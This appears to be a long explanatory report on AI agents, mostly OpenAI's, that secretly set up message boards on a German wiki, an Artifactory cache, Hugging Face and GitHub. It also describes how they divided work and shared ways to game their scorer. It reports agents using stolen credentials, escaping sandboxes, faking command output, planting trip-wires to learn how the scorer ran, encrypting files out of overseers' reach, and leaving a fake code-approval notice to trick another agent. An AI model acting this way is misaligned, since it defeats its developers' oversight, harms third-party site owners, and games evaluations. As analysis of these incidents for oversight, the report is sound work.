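Willison thinks the agents knew about the weakness in old wiki software and looked for sites that had it. The edits of May 11 support this, because an agent that posts a test link is checking whether it can write. There is also some evidence that different models would have the same idea. When the four researchers asked Kimi K3, which is not an OpenAI model, what kinds of software might have this weakness, its answer included early wikis, and it then listed the software behind DSEWiki second among them. Thousands of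 copies of one model could easily have come up with the same list and so chosen the same sites without communicating.

But many wikis run on such software, and investigators have since found traces of the agents on more than ten other sites. A search for suitable software explains why the agents chose this kind of wiki, but not why DSEWiki received about 92% of the edits in the published data.

Imitation could explain that. An agent that reached DSEWiki in mid-June found answers to its own test there, but would have found nothing on most other wikis. Being able to leave notes isn't enough to start a conversation. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that agents probably run by OpenAI took notes about their tasks on systems belonging to the Wikimedia Foundation, which found no sign that the notes had led to coordination. The problem with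 imitation as an explanation is that earlier posts could influence only agents that had already found the wiki or a link to it.

Willison also suggests that training taught the model to visit the wiki. If runs that used the wiki scored better and training rewarded them, later copies might have started out inclined to visit it. This would help explain the sudden jump on June 16, and it would fit OpenAI's belief that its models picked up the habit of messaging in training.

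A simpler possible explanation for the jump is that OpenAI launched many more runs that week. New runs drove much of the Artifactory board's growth in July. Von Arx and colleagues also don't know whether the task was part of training or a test, and a model does not learn from a test. Willison said he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny the idea, but the company had published no details of the incident when Wiener Zeitung published *Angriff auf österreichische Website*.

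The first few actions of the June runs could largely settle how agents found DSEWiki. An agent that had learned about the site in training would probably go straight there, while one that was searching would try other sites first. OpenAI has not released those transcripts. For now, the most likely account is that the first agents found DSEWiki by searching and that their posts then gave later agents a reason to stay. It is still unclear how so many later agents found it.

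### How much copying can explain

An agent's behaviour after it reached the wiki is easier to study. It could look only at the page it was editing and a feed of the latest edits across the site. The wiki had no directory, the agents did not make one, and 88% of the pages had no links from any other page. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore reconstruct what each agent could see just before it wrote. They studied how agents working on test pages under 1,201 names chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages.

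In all three cases, agents chose options roughly in proportion to how often those options appeared in front of them. If a page took up a fifth of the last 100 lines in the feed, agents picked it about a fifth of the time. When an agent added to an existing page that was new to it, that page was in those 100 lines nearly nine times out of ten.

A page with many recent edits usually has many authors, so agents might have been choosing pages for their popularity. To check, De Marzo and colleagues compared pages that had similar numbers of authors but took up different amounts of the feed. A page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. When they instead compared pages with roughly the same number of lines, those with a few authors were about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as those with hardly any, and further authors made no difference.

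They then simulated a wiki on which agents have no preferences. Each time a simulated agent needs a new page, it creates one with a probability of 26%, the rate in the real data. Otherwise it picks a line at random from the last 100 in the feed and writes on that page. This puts the page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. That alone concentrates agents on a few pages almost as strongly as on the real wiki.

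| Agents that met on a page | Share of pages, real wiki | Share of pages, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The usernames followed a similar pattern. Each was made of capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The 1,201 names used only 256 distinct pieces, 4,128 times in total. "Watcher" was common on June 17 and "Scout" on June 20. When a piece became ten percentage points more common among the last 30 names, a newcomer's chance of using it rose by about eight points. The same increase among the 30 names before those raised it by only about two points.

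In a second simulation, newcomers copy 93% of their pieces from recent names and invent the rest. It produced 252 different pieces and used the most popular one 477 times, compared with 432 times in reality. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% rate of invention to fit those two numbers, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation also reproduces the frequencies of all the other pieces fairly well, which is a better test.

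For wording, they took 17 cases where agents could write the same thing in two ways, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round. They describe the chance that an agent writes form A with this formula:

$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page. The μ terms represent habit. μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A even when it sees only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Their sum averages about 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, and is 0.28 for typographic choices such as "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed".

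Suppose 80% of the uses on a page have form A. With the habit terms for coined terms, μ_A = 0.05 and μ_B = 0.04, the next agent writes A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%. With those for typography, 0.14 each, the probability is about 72%. This small difference matters over many posts. If agents keep copying, the share of A drifts towards μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), where habit and copying balance. The pull towards that point is proportional to μ_A + μ_B, so it is about three times as strong for typography as for coined terms. Because the pull is weaker for coined terms, one that gets an early lead by accident can keep it for a long time.

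De Marzo and colleagues conclude that such a group is easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the conventions for everyone after. Steering it would require no access to the model or to OpenAI's systems. They say an outsider could plant, among other things, claims about the right answer.

That last step goes further than their data. They measured where agents wrote, what agents called themselves and how agents worded things, but not whether agents would believe a false answer. An agent that had time to look up the figure could have caught the mistake, though one with 13 seconds probably could not. Some laboratory evidence suggests that language models are not selective about what they copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language models copied one another's guesses more often than people did, but the correlation between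 how much an agent copied and how well it did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms in the same experiment.

It is also hard to tell whether agents copied each other or wrote similar things because they had the same starting point. Agents on one page were usually doing the same task at about the same time, and may well have been copies of one model. If their instructions used a particular term, they would all write it without having read each other's posts. A burst of names containing "OECD" could have appeared because OpenAI had started a batch of OECD questions that day. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that they know what an agent could see but not what it read. The coined terms are the best evidence for copying, since a newcomer would be unlikely to invent the same ones. Someone could test this properly by setting up a closed wiki, varying the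 existing posts at random and seeing what new agents write.

Even if the result holds up, copying explains how conventions spread but not how they start, because whoever made the first backup page had no earlier one on the wiki to copy.

### Whether the wiki agents were the ones on the Artifactory board

Von Arx and colleagues believe the wiki agents were probably a different group from the agents on the Artifactory board. The wiki agents' task was to look up statistics, while the board agents' task was to break into software. The last wiki edits came six days before PHASEONE10841's first message, and the wiki runs lasted only an hour or two, so the same runs can't have taken part in both. No one has reported messages passing between the wiki and the board.

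The two groups may still have been related in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the wiki's backup pages explain why messages on the Artifactory board began with "zz". This link seems weak, since the letters put a page last on the wiki but a message first on the board, and the board's founder had a closer example to copy in the "zzhacked" repository. But both groups worked out how to exploit alphabetical order, perhaps because their underlying models had something in common.

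The timing in May is harder to dismiss, because agents made their first known test edit on a public wiki one day before the first message in Artifactory. This could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have recently started using a model or training method that made agents more likely to look for ways to communicate. Knowing which model ran the wiki agents would help decide between these explanations.

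Mowshowitz points out that the wiki agents had an ordinary, harmless assignment. They still found somewhere to write to one another, and used it to cheat. If the groups did arise separately, this rules out explaining the Artifactory board by saying that agents look for a way around their limits only when they are given an impossible task or a hacking test.

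## Other places agents have used, including servers they hosted

Most of the messages that have come to light were on the Artifactory board or DSEWiki, but agents also wrote in many smaller places. The evidence for these varies so much that it helps to grade each case:

- Confirmed: the organisation that ran the agents has acknowledged it.
- Documented: outsiders have published details of what the agents wrote, or the owner of the affected system has reported it.
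- Claimed: the case depends on a count or an identification that nobody else has checked.

### Minor channels of the July agents

The agents on the Artifactory board also wrote elsewhere in Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found that they used properties and made-up discussion pages, and made directories in at least one other section of the cache. OpenAI's estimate implies that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised traffic in Artifactory. If its 70,000 messages and files were exactly 95%, the other channels would have held about 3,700.

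Some exchanges took place entirely outside Artifactory. OpenAI found agents sharing files on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, as did Wijk and colleagues. In its Black Hat talk, OpenAI also mentioned shared files at a place it called only "organization 1". Scans of the transcripts suggest these channels carried a small minority of the messages. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so agents that communicated only elsewhere would probably be missing.

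Outsiders have examined some of the Hugging Face material. The LessWrong post *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes a public repository where agents used a stolen staff credential to store their scripts' output, some in plain text and some encrypted. HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face agent intrusion analysis* reports that the security company found complete working records from earlier runs of what the company considers the same line of agents. Anyone could have opened these files, although nobody had meant to publish them. They cover a narrow window of a single day.

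An overseer can easily see that the encrypted files exist but can't read them without the key, so they fit neither of the usual categories, open messages and steganography.

The confirmed list is probably incomplete. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to make several kinds of improvised boards since at least May.

### Websites found after the German wiki

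Within hours of the wiki story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had given the published wiki posts to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases, Axios reports. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. An update to the original wiki report added ten sites.

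Other reports give different totals. The Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) gives more than ten sites, based on six groups of independent investigators and data that Reuters reviewed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives at least 12. The highest count, 30, comes from TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, gli agenti IA si parlano tra loro su 30 siti web*, which describes the activity as closer to spam than to an attack. That article treats the 3,700 names on DSEWiki as 3,700 agents, so its count deserves some caution. These totals can't be added together because they overlap. For example, Axios and Nolan both mention the same chemistry wiki.

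That wiki, one of the better-documented finds, was built by a high school teacher for a class. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Both are far smaller than DSEWiki, and Axios says most of the others consist of a handful of posts.

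Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the four researchers who reported the German wiki, told Nolan that the agents had tried many venues and approaches before and after the period covered by the original report. This fits the idea that agents searched widely for somewhere to write and that only a few places attracted many of them.

It is less certain whose agents they were. Nolan and Reuters attribute them to OpenAI based on the investigators' work, but Axios reports that most of the Swarmchasers' sites had not been traced to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point. The search method is also biased, because searching for phrases from one group of agents will mostly find that group or very similar agents, and will miss agents that write differently. The six sets of investigators are also less independent than they seem if they all started from the same published posts.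 Imitation by pranksters is a smaller worry, at least for posts reliably dated before September 4, when the wiki data became public.

### Traces without a conversation

Several finds show agents writing where they shouldn't have, without any sign that other agents replied.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had already reported that agents took notes on its systems. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that agents linked to OpenAI made unauthorised test edits to articles, though the edits never appeared publicly, and tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. They also sent millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May. Infostart's account is third-hand, but it originates with Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's head of product and technology. The foundation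 can see its own systems, so it is better placed to know what happened there than volunteers who find a few posts on a stranger's site.

At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. According to Nolan, these requests recorded the agents' queries to an FBI crime-statistics site, along with one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. Other agents could have read the log, but it is unclear whether any did. Agents had collected such keys from places where people had carelessly left them. The statistics were public, and the investigators say the agents only got around limits on automated access. A comment on LessWrong's copy of the collusion.wiki report traces related activity to the university's link shortener, where someone or something had created short links to US government files on June 18.

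OpenAI has since published a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. In one case it describes, an agent could not find a source for its answer, so it put a file online and planned to present that as evidence. The agent published the file without permission, but the file was not a message board because it was meant for the person or program judging the answer rather than for other agents.

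### Agents from another company

Anthropic's agents are the clearest case from outside OpenAI. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

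One agent used this access to leave public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

Two secondary accounts disagree about how this started. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the login to its own GitHub account so that other runs could use it. The security company NeuralTrust says on its blog that an agent exposed a login while setting up a way to control its own operation, and that agents in other runs found it. Some thought they had discovered a competitor, while others recognised another copy of themselves. One agent wrote a file of informal ground rules for those sharing its infrastructure. If NeuralTrust is right,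 the exchange began with something an agent had left for its own use, much as OpenAI says its agents' boards often did.

Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as an example of other companies' agents improvising message boards. "Board" is a loose term for a few messages, a shared account and some rules, but the case passes all three tests for a self-created space. It also limits how much OpenAI's delegation tools can explain, because Anthropic's model wasn't trained with them, though Anthropic may train its models in a similar way.

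In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. It also warns that it saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions.

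According to Willison's account of AISI's technical paper, a Mythos 5 agent that wanted to get malicious code into a real software project left the next AI agent a fake notice that the code had been approved. It was trying to trick whichever agent came along, so this doesn't count as cooperation.

| Place | What agents did there | Grade | Did other agents use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other parts of Artifactory | Left messages | Confirmed | Yes |
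| Outside file service, Hugging Face datasets | Shared files | Confirmed | Yes |
| GitHub, during AISI's tests | Left messages, accounts and instructions | Confirmed | Yes |
| Text-sharing sites | Exchanged over 100 messages | Documented | Yes |
| Chemistry wiki | Made close to 30 edits with links | Documented | Probably |
| Wikimedia's systems | Made test edits and took notes | Documented | No sign of it |
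| Vanderbilt's public log | Left queries and a key | Documented | Unclear |
| Most other sites on the volunteers' lists | Left a handful of posts | Claimed | Unclear |

AISI ran the agents in the third row but did not develop them.

### Servers of their own

All of these places belonged to somebody else, who could delete the messages or close the site. An agent could avoid this by running its own server. The wiki agents took a step towards this, since collusion.wiki reports that they used tunnels, connections that can make services in an agent's sandbox reachable from outside.

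A message board hosted in a sandbox disappears when the run ends. Pages on the wiki usually lasted far longer than the runs that produced them, so a neglected wiki was a better place than an agent's own server to leave answers for a later cohort.

The July agents gained access to a sandbox that was not tied to their runs. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The agents ran code on it, and they built and maintained shared tools that used it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues say Modal's own systems were not at fault. The agents' use of the sandbox is probably the closest that agents have come to running a server together, but the machine was the customer's, and the agents used it mainly to get out of their own sandboxes and kept their discussions in Artifactory.

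No public account so far describes agents setting up a chat or social media server on their own initiative. The secret chat room that Denar.mk mentions is the Artifactory board. The lack of accounts is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because volunteers find agents by searching public pages for known phrases, which would miss a private chat server. The developer's transcripts would be a much better place to look.

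### What federation would change

The possibility matters most for federated systems, in which independent servers exchange messages. Email is one example, since a person with an account at one company can write to someone at another. On the social network Mastodon, each server has its own owner and users, and when someone posts, their server sends copies to their followers' servers. In the chat system Matrix, every server with a member in a room keeps its own copy of the room's messages, so the conversation can continue even if the server where it started shuts down.

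On a federated network, no single owner could remove every copy of the messages. OpenAI could shut down the agents' repositories because it ran Artifactory, and GitHub could help AISI remove what the agents had left because everything was on GitHub. The owner of a Mastodon server can delete a post and ask other servers to do the same, but can't force them to. Someone would have to contact each server's owner, and some might not answer.

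This protection has limits. If all the servers ran on one developer's machines, that developer could still turn them all off. Owners of federated servers can also refuse to exchange messages with a server that causes trouble. Most importantly, agents can only use messages they can reach, so a developer that cuts its sandboxes off from the network doesn't have to delete any copies.

Some systems with linked servers would suit agents better than others. IRC, an old chat system, passes messages between servers but normally doesn't store them, so agents online at the same time could talk, but a new cohort couldn't read the earlier messages.

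Agents may not gain much from federation. The moderator of DSEWiki couldn't keep up with the agents, and their other sites had different owners. Those sites didn't automatically copy content from one to another, so each new one started out empty.

### Three conditions for a space to form

The cases have enough in common to suggest what a place needs before agents can use it as a message board.

Agents first need write access, which is easier to get than developers seem to have assumed. OpenAI's agents had permission to install packages or read the web, and both permissions included some ability to write. One commenter on the collusion.wiki report points out that even reading a page sends a request, which the server usually logs. If the server publishes its log, as in the Vanderbilt case, any visitor can write a small amount of text there.

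Messages also have to last until another agent reads them. That may take a few minutes if the agents are working side by side, or days if the reader is in a later cohort. Artifactory kept directory names indefinitely, and GitHub kept the Mythos 5 agent's instructions until people removed them.

Finally, other agents need a way to find the messages. Most of the small sites probably failed because they didn't have one. An agent can write on any of thousands of old wikis, but its note is useless if the next agent picks a different one. On Artifactory, every agent that listed the cache saw the same messages at the top. AISI's agents were working on the same challenge, and at least one of them searched GitHub for words related to it, so others may well have found the shared account the same way.

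Copies of one model have an advantage in choosing the same place without communicating. Economists use the term "focal point" for a choice that people make without talking because each expects the others to make it, such as meeting under the station clock. Copies of a model may not need to think about one another if they search in the same order, as the wiki agents may have done.

Messages can accumulate only where all three conditions are met, but plenty of public websites meet them and have no known agent conversations. The agents also need a reason to look for help, which a hard task with a deadline or an unnoticed fault seems to provide.

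### Why a rare idea becomes likely across thousands of runs

Even if agents seldom think of founding a board, one of them may do so when a developer launches enough runs. Suppose that each of N runs founds a board with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given run does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one board is therefore:

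$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Take p = 1/10,000 and N = 20,000. The chance that no run founds a board is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%, which leaves about 86% for at least one. On average there would be two founders. Nobody has measured p, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how much the number of runs matters:

| Runs | Chance of at least one board if p = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|
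| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A developer that first tried the same set-up with 100 runs would almost certainly see nothing unusual.

AISI's case doesn't fit this value of p very well. With 122 runs, the chance of at least one founder would be only about 1.2%. For that chance to reach 50%, p would have to be about 1 in 176. Either AISI saw something very unlikely, or agents with a hard task and open internet access set up such spaces much more often than once in 10,000 runs. The second seems more plausible, though a single case can't give a reliable rate.

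The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of one model are not. They have the same weights and usually the same tools, and many have the same task. If one copy tends to explore a package store when it gets stuck, the others probably do too. If a developer doesn't know whether its model has this tendency, that uncertainty applies to every copy, so it doesn't average out as more copies are launched.

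Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the model never founds boards and a 50% chance that each run founds one with probability 2/10,000. The average is still 1/10,000, but the overall chance of at least one board falls from 86% to about 49%. In the first case there will be no board however many runs the developer launches, and in the second the chance of at least one is about 98%.

At the extreme, if either every copy set up a board or none did, the chance of any board would be 1 in 10,000. Shared tendencies therefore make a board less likely for a given average p, but they also make it more likely that several runs will set one up if any do. A developer that finds one board should expect more, and if it removes the board but runs the same model on the same tasks, it should expect another.

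Between May and July, OpenAI's agents kept finding new ways to leave messages, which looks like a shared tendency. The two boards of July 8 aren't enough to show one, because tens of thousands of independent runs could easily produce two founders. OpenAI could test for a shared tendency by counting the agents in each batch of runs that tried to start a board before they had seen one. If the runs were independent and equally likely to found boards, batches of the same size would have roughly similar counts. If a shared tendency matters, some models or tasks would produce many founders and others almost none.

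## How agents divided work and kept order on the board

Nobody ran the Artifactory board, and any agent could post on it under any name. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to delete messages but never saw one succeed, so posts from about 1,200 agents piled up in a single list. When this caused problems, the agents developed ways to sort messages, divide work and avoid clashes. OpenAI also concluded that the agents had built a structured protocol that let them address one another, pass on tools and files, and resolve conflicting actions. The protocol worked well in some cases and badly in others.

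### How to read a message

When the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, shared its notes on July 9, it was answering a request from the new agent with the same task. The request was one long directory name, with these main parts:

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `zzASK` | A question, with the "zz" that kept messages at the top of the listing |
| `PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841` | The sender and the addressee |
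| `OS0829` | Probably the time, 08:29 UTC |
| `EXACT_DUP` | The sender has exactly the same task |
| `CAN_YOU_SHARE` | The start of the request, which is for the founder's notes |
| `REPLY_zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]` | The label to put on the answer |

The word in square brackets replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. Wijk and colleagues don't explain "OS", but another agent's note from 21:13 UTC contains "OS2113". The sender also promised to credit the founder and collaborate.

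The founder began its answer with the requested label, `zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]`. It offered to send its notes in pieces and warned that the scorer would be strict about how an agent had obtained its flag. Directory names have no reply function, so only the label connected the answer to the question. PHASEONE[big] could look for names that began with that label and skip the rest of the list.

Agents often took their names from their tasks. The names 23619B and 23619E, for example, seem to have belonged to two agents with the same task, and such agents sometimes formed teams. Wijk and colleagues at first mistook PHASEONE, an agent's name, for a stage in one of the board's projects. Once they could trace messages to transcripts, they found that each name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional mix-ups.

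Some answers came quickly. One urgent question has the time 17:04 in its name, and the reply has 17:10. Agents didn't always get what they asked for, though. When one asked another for a working exploit, the second replied that its own was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the exact version of its software. Agents also made a few trades. In one, two agents each ran a monitoring process for the other in case one crashed.

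Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but messages that shared information or ideas later took over. By the end of July 13, agents had posted 19,261 of the former and 37,386 of the latter, a category that includes answers. They had also added several conventions. One message can count in more than one row of this table:

| Convention | Earliest known use | Number by the end of July 13 |
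|---|---|---|
| Messages to or from a named agent | July 9 or earlier | 24,778 |
| Files split into pieces | July 9 | 5,161 files |
| Mailboxes | July 9 | 19,504 messages |
| Holds, vetoes and other coordination | July 9 or earlier | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | July 13 | 429 |

The first figure is probably far too low, because Wijk and colleagues counted a message as addressed only if it opened with a word for a reply, followed almost immediately by "to" or "from". That rule would exclude both messages in the exchange between PHASEONE[big] and the founder.

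### Files and mailboxes

Agents began splitting files into pieces on the morning of July 9. They came up with many formats and never settled on one, but many agents had scripts that sent and reassembled files. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files, including some posted after July 13, and more than three quarters were in the same compressed format. Agents appear to have encrypted 28 of the files.

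Wijk and colleagues could fully decode 4,489 of the files that agents had split into entries, and these averaged about 138 entries each. The other 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted and averaged about 314 entries. Longer files had more chances to go wrong, for instance when an agent stopped partway through sending one. Some of the failures may also be due to the decoding method.

Sharing files probably helped some discoveries spread. At least three agents seem to have found a way to fake the output of their own commands before an agent called GSTX[big] did so on July 9, but few others adopted their methods. GSTX[big] posted code that other agents could use straight away, and by the end of the day at least 30 runs had faked some output. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the easy-to-use code may explain why this method spread, though they caution that their reconstructed timestamps could be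 inaccurate, so they may have the order of discovery wrong.

By that evening, the board had become hard to read. A listing of its top level was 14 megabytes, roughly four times the length of *War and Peace*. At 21:13 UTC, an agent called AIC71C made a separate directory where others could leave messages for it and announced this on the board, but nobody ever used the directory.

About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem and made its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the first one. It asked other agents to reply there. A few minutes later it tried to leave a message in 23619B's inbox, which didn't exist yet. About five hours after that, 23619B wrote in 23619E's inbox. By July 11 that inbox held 12 messages, some from a third agent with the same task number, and 23619B had made an inbox too.

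Another inbox appeared about eight hours after 23619E's. Within seven minutes, a third agent had copied the idea, reasoning that its own inbox would be shorter to read than the full list. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found, and the copied inbox eventually collected 124 entries. By July 13, mailboxes held 19,504 messages, although the count may include some shared channels.

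AIC71C and 23619E had almost the same idea, and both announced it. The second inbox may have succeeded because 23619E's partners on the same task had a reason to keep writing to it.

### Holds and vetoes

Mailboxes did not stop two agents from changing the same file, so agents used a small set of command words: HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, GO to approve a plan and VETO to block one. They also called the agent responsible for a file or job its "owner". The board enforced none of this, so it worked only when agents chose to comply.

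One team kept a modified file in Artifactory's cache. Agent B owned the file, and the team had agreed that only one agent should write there. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D tested its own copy while it waited. D hesitated to break the single-writer rule, so it looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited and then uploaded a replacement. D announced a countdown to uploading its copy and went ahead when nobody vetoed the plan. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and promised not to write to the cache itself.

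One agent also asked the board for consent or a veto before deciding whether to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It had found email credentials on a machine the agents had broken into. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent accepted the veto and didn't send the email.

The same system gave much less protection when another agent proposed something with higher stakes. The agent said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed the plan, waited only about 40 seconds, and proceeded when no veto came. Hardly anyone could have objected in time, because agents saw new messages only when they next looked at the board, and even the quick reply to the urgent question had taken about six minutes.

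Agents could also treat silence as permission when nobody had proposed anything. One agent gained credentials for a cloud service, saw no HOLD against using them, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

Some agents ignored holds. One agent discovered that another had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, so a job about to run would do the wrong thing. It suspected that the other agent was reckless or malicious, and planned to revert the change and post a VETO. In another case, an agent noticed that many others were violating a hold but decided to respect it anyway.

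Wijk and colleagues conclude that these conventions varied in effectiveness, and that agents seemed to follow them reasonably in many cases. They don't give a rate, but someone could estimate one by randomly sampling holds and checking what other agents did next.

### Signed messages

A veto was of little use if agents couldn't tell who had posted it, and anyone could post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, which had set off an action it didn't intend. A different agent worried in its chain of thought that somebody might be impersonating agents on purpose.

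An agent called CDA23, one of the main coordinators that day, began adding a digital signature to each of its important messages. It signed them with a secret key and posted a linked public key on the board under its name, so other agents could check the signatures. An agent without the secret key couldn't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one message wouldn't be valid on another.

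The scheme proved that whoever had posted the public key had also written the later messages, but it could not prove who CDA23 was, so an impostor that posted a key first would have passed every check. An agent could still tell whether a new HOLD came from the same coordinator as the last one. Wijk and colleagues think this was the scheme's purpose, though they did not find the transcript of the agent that set it up.

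CDA23 posted its key at 07:33, and 18 other agents had posted theirs by 09:51. Together they signed 429 messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. One agent planned to sign only high-stakes messages, and another seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Most of the board's activity was over by the time the keys appeared, so signatures had little influence on the attack on Hugging Face, which ended that day.

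### How agents handed out work

PHASEONE[big] learned from the founder's notes that it did not need to inspect one piece of source code again, and that other agents were already exploring a possible way out of the sandbox. The founder had some budget left and later tried a tool that another agent had posted.

PHASEONE[big] decided early on to delegate, and it wanted to reduce duplicated work. At 09:41, little more than an hour after its first question, it split a project with another agent and listed the parts each should take. At 10:21 it gave a third agent a different part, along with the areas to avoid and the label to use for its report. In a later assignment, it also asked for negative results.

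PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Its share was close to 20% on July 9 but had fallen to about 5% by July 11, as it did less and other coordinators did more.

PHASEONE[big] influenced more agents than these percentages suggest, because agents often passed part of a job on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 out of 1,200 agents.

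One project shows how work moved from agent to agent. An agent called 49903 thought of setting "trip-wires", scripts that would keep running after an agent had submitted its answer and report to the board what the scorer did. Several agents tried this on July 9, but interest soon faded. PHASEONE[big] read their reports and put new agents in charge of the project. Those agents looked for volunteers, who had to put their own tasks at risk. Early on July 11, a volunteer called URI23816B, with help from several other agents, reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. It had taken the agents about two days to learn part of one command, but later agents could use it to aim their own trip-wires better.

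PHASEONE[big] was more like a very busy project manager, one of several, than a boss. About nine in ten assignments came from other agents, and it had no obvious way to reward or punish anyone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* is therefore only partly right to describe the agents as a "sprawling hierarchy" with PHASEONE[big] as the new boss.

The main coordinators also changed with the work. On July 11, when most agents turned to Hugging Face, JAN183411 took a leading role after making a breakthrough there. Together with an agent called LILY, it assigned others to separate "lanes". PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work, mainly because it hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest.

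It is hard to tell how much the board depended on its coordinators. An AI analysis picked out the 11 most important ones in the attack, and all of them had stopped running by early July 12. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but many ordinary agents had stopped at the same time.

### False alarms and wrong theories

Agents shared results so quickly that they also shared mistakes. They sometimes triggered early trip-wires by accident, then had to apologise and explain that the scorer hadn't been involved.

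Container resets caused more confusion. Now and then an agent's computing environment crashed and restarted, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Messages on the board survived, so agents started backing up their notes there. In one transcript, an agent found messages it could not remember sending. Agents wanted to predict or cause resets because they hoped a reset would load an easier version of their test or erase part of their transcript.

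The first report of a reset came early on July 9. An agent soon volunteered to try causing one, announced the attempt and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew more worried and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Agents then developed a series of theories about what caused the resets:

- One early theory blamed a shortage of memory. Agents dropped it after many of them reported resets when memory was not short.
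- On the evening of July 9, an agent called OUR057A decided that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one. Its prediction was wrong, and other agents soon pointed this out.
- After two larger waves around midnight on July 10, ARC23991NEW assumed that the next gap would be similar. It persuaded other agents to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later than it had predicted.

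PHASEONE[big] had meanwhile put an agent in charge of studying resets, without much progress. An agent called NEWSIG took a better approach and built an automatic log that posted regular signals to the board, so that when the signals stopped, other agents would know exactly when the reset had happened. The signals stopped early on July 12, which seems to have revealed a minor detail of how resets worked.

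The agents could therefore correct one another when evidence came in. But a confidently worded message could change other agents' plans before anyone checked it, and agents with little budget left couldn't make up the lost time.

### What the agents achieved together

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The trip-wires are the best example. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn from its own submission, but other agents can read what its script posts afterwards. A group can also risk an experiment that may end one member's run, because the others will still have the result. A lone agent with enough time might have managed other projects, such as building shared tools to reach the internet.

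During the period studied, the agents never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to get past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. An experiment could test this by comparing agents that share a board with agents that have the same total budget but no board. OpenAI has shut down HPIM, but GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board and could be tested instead.

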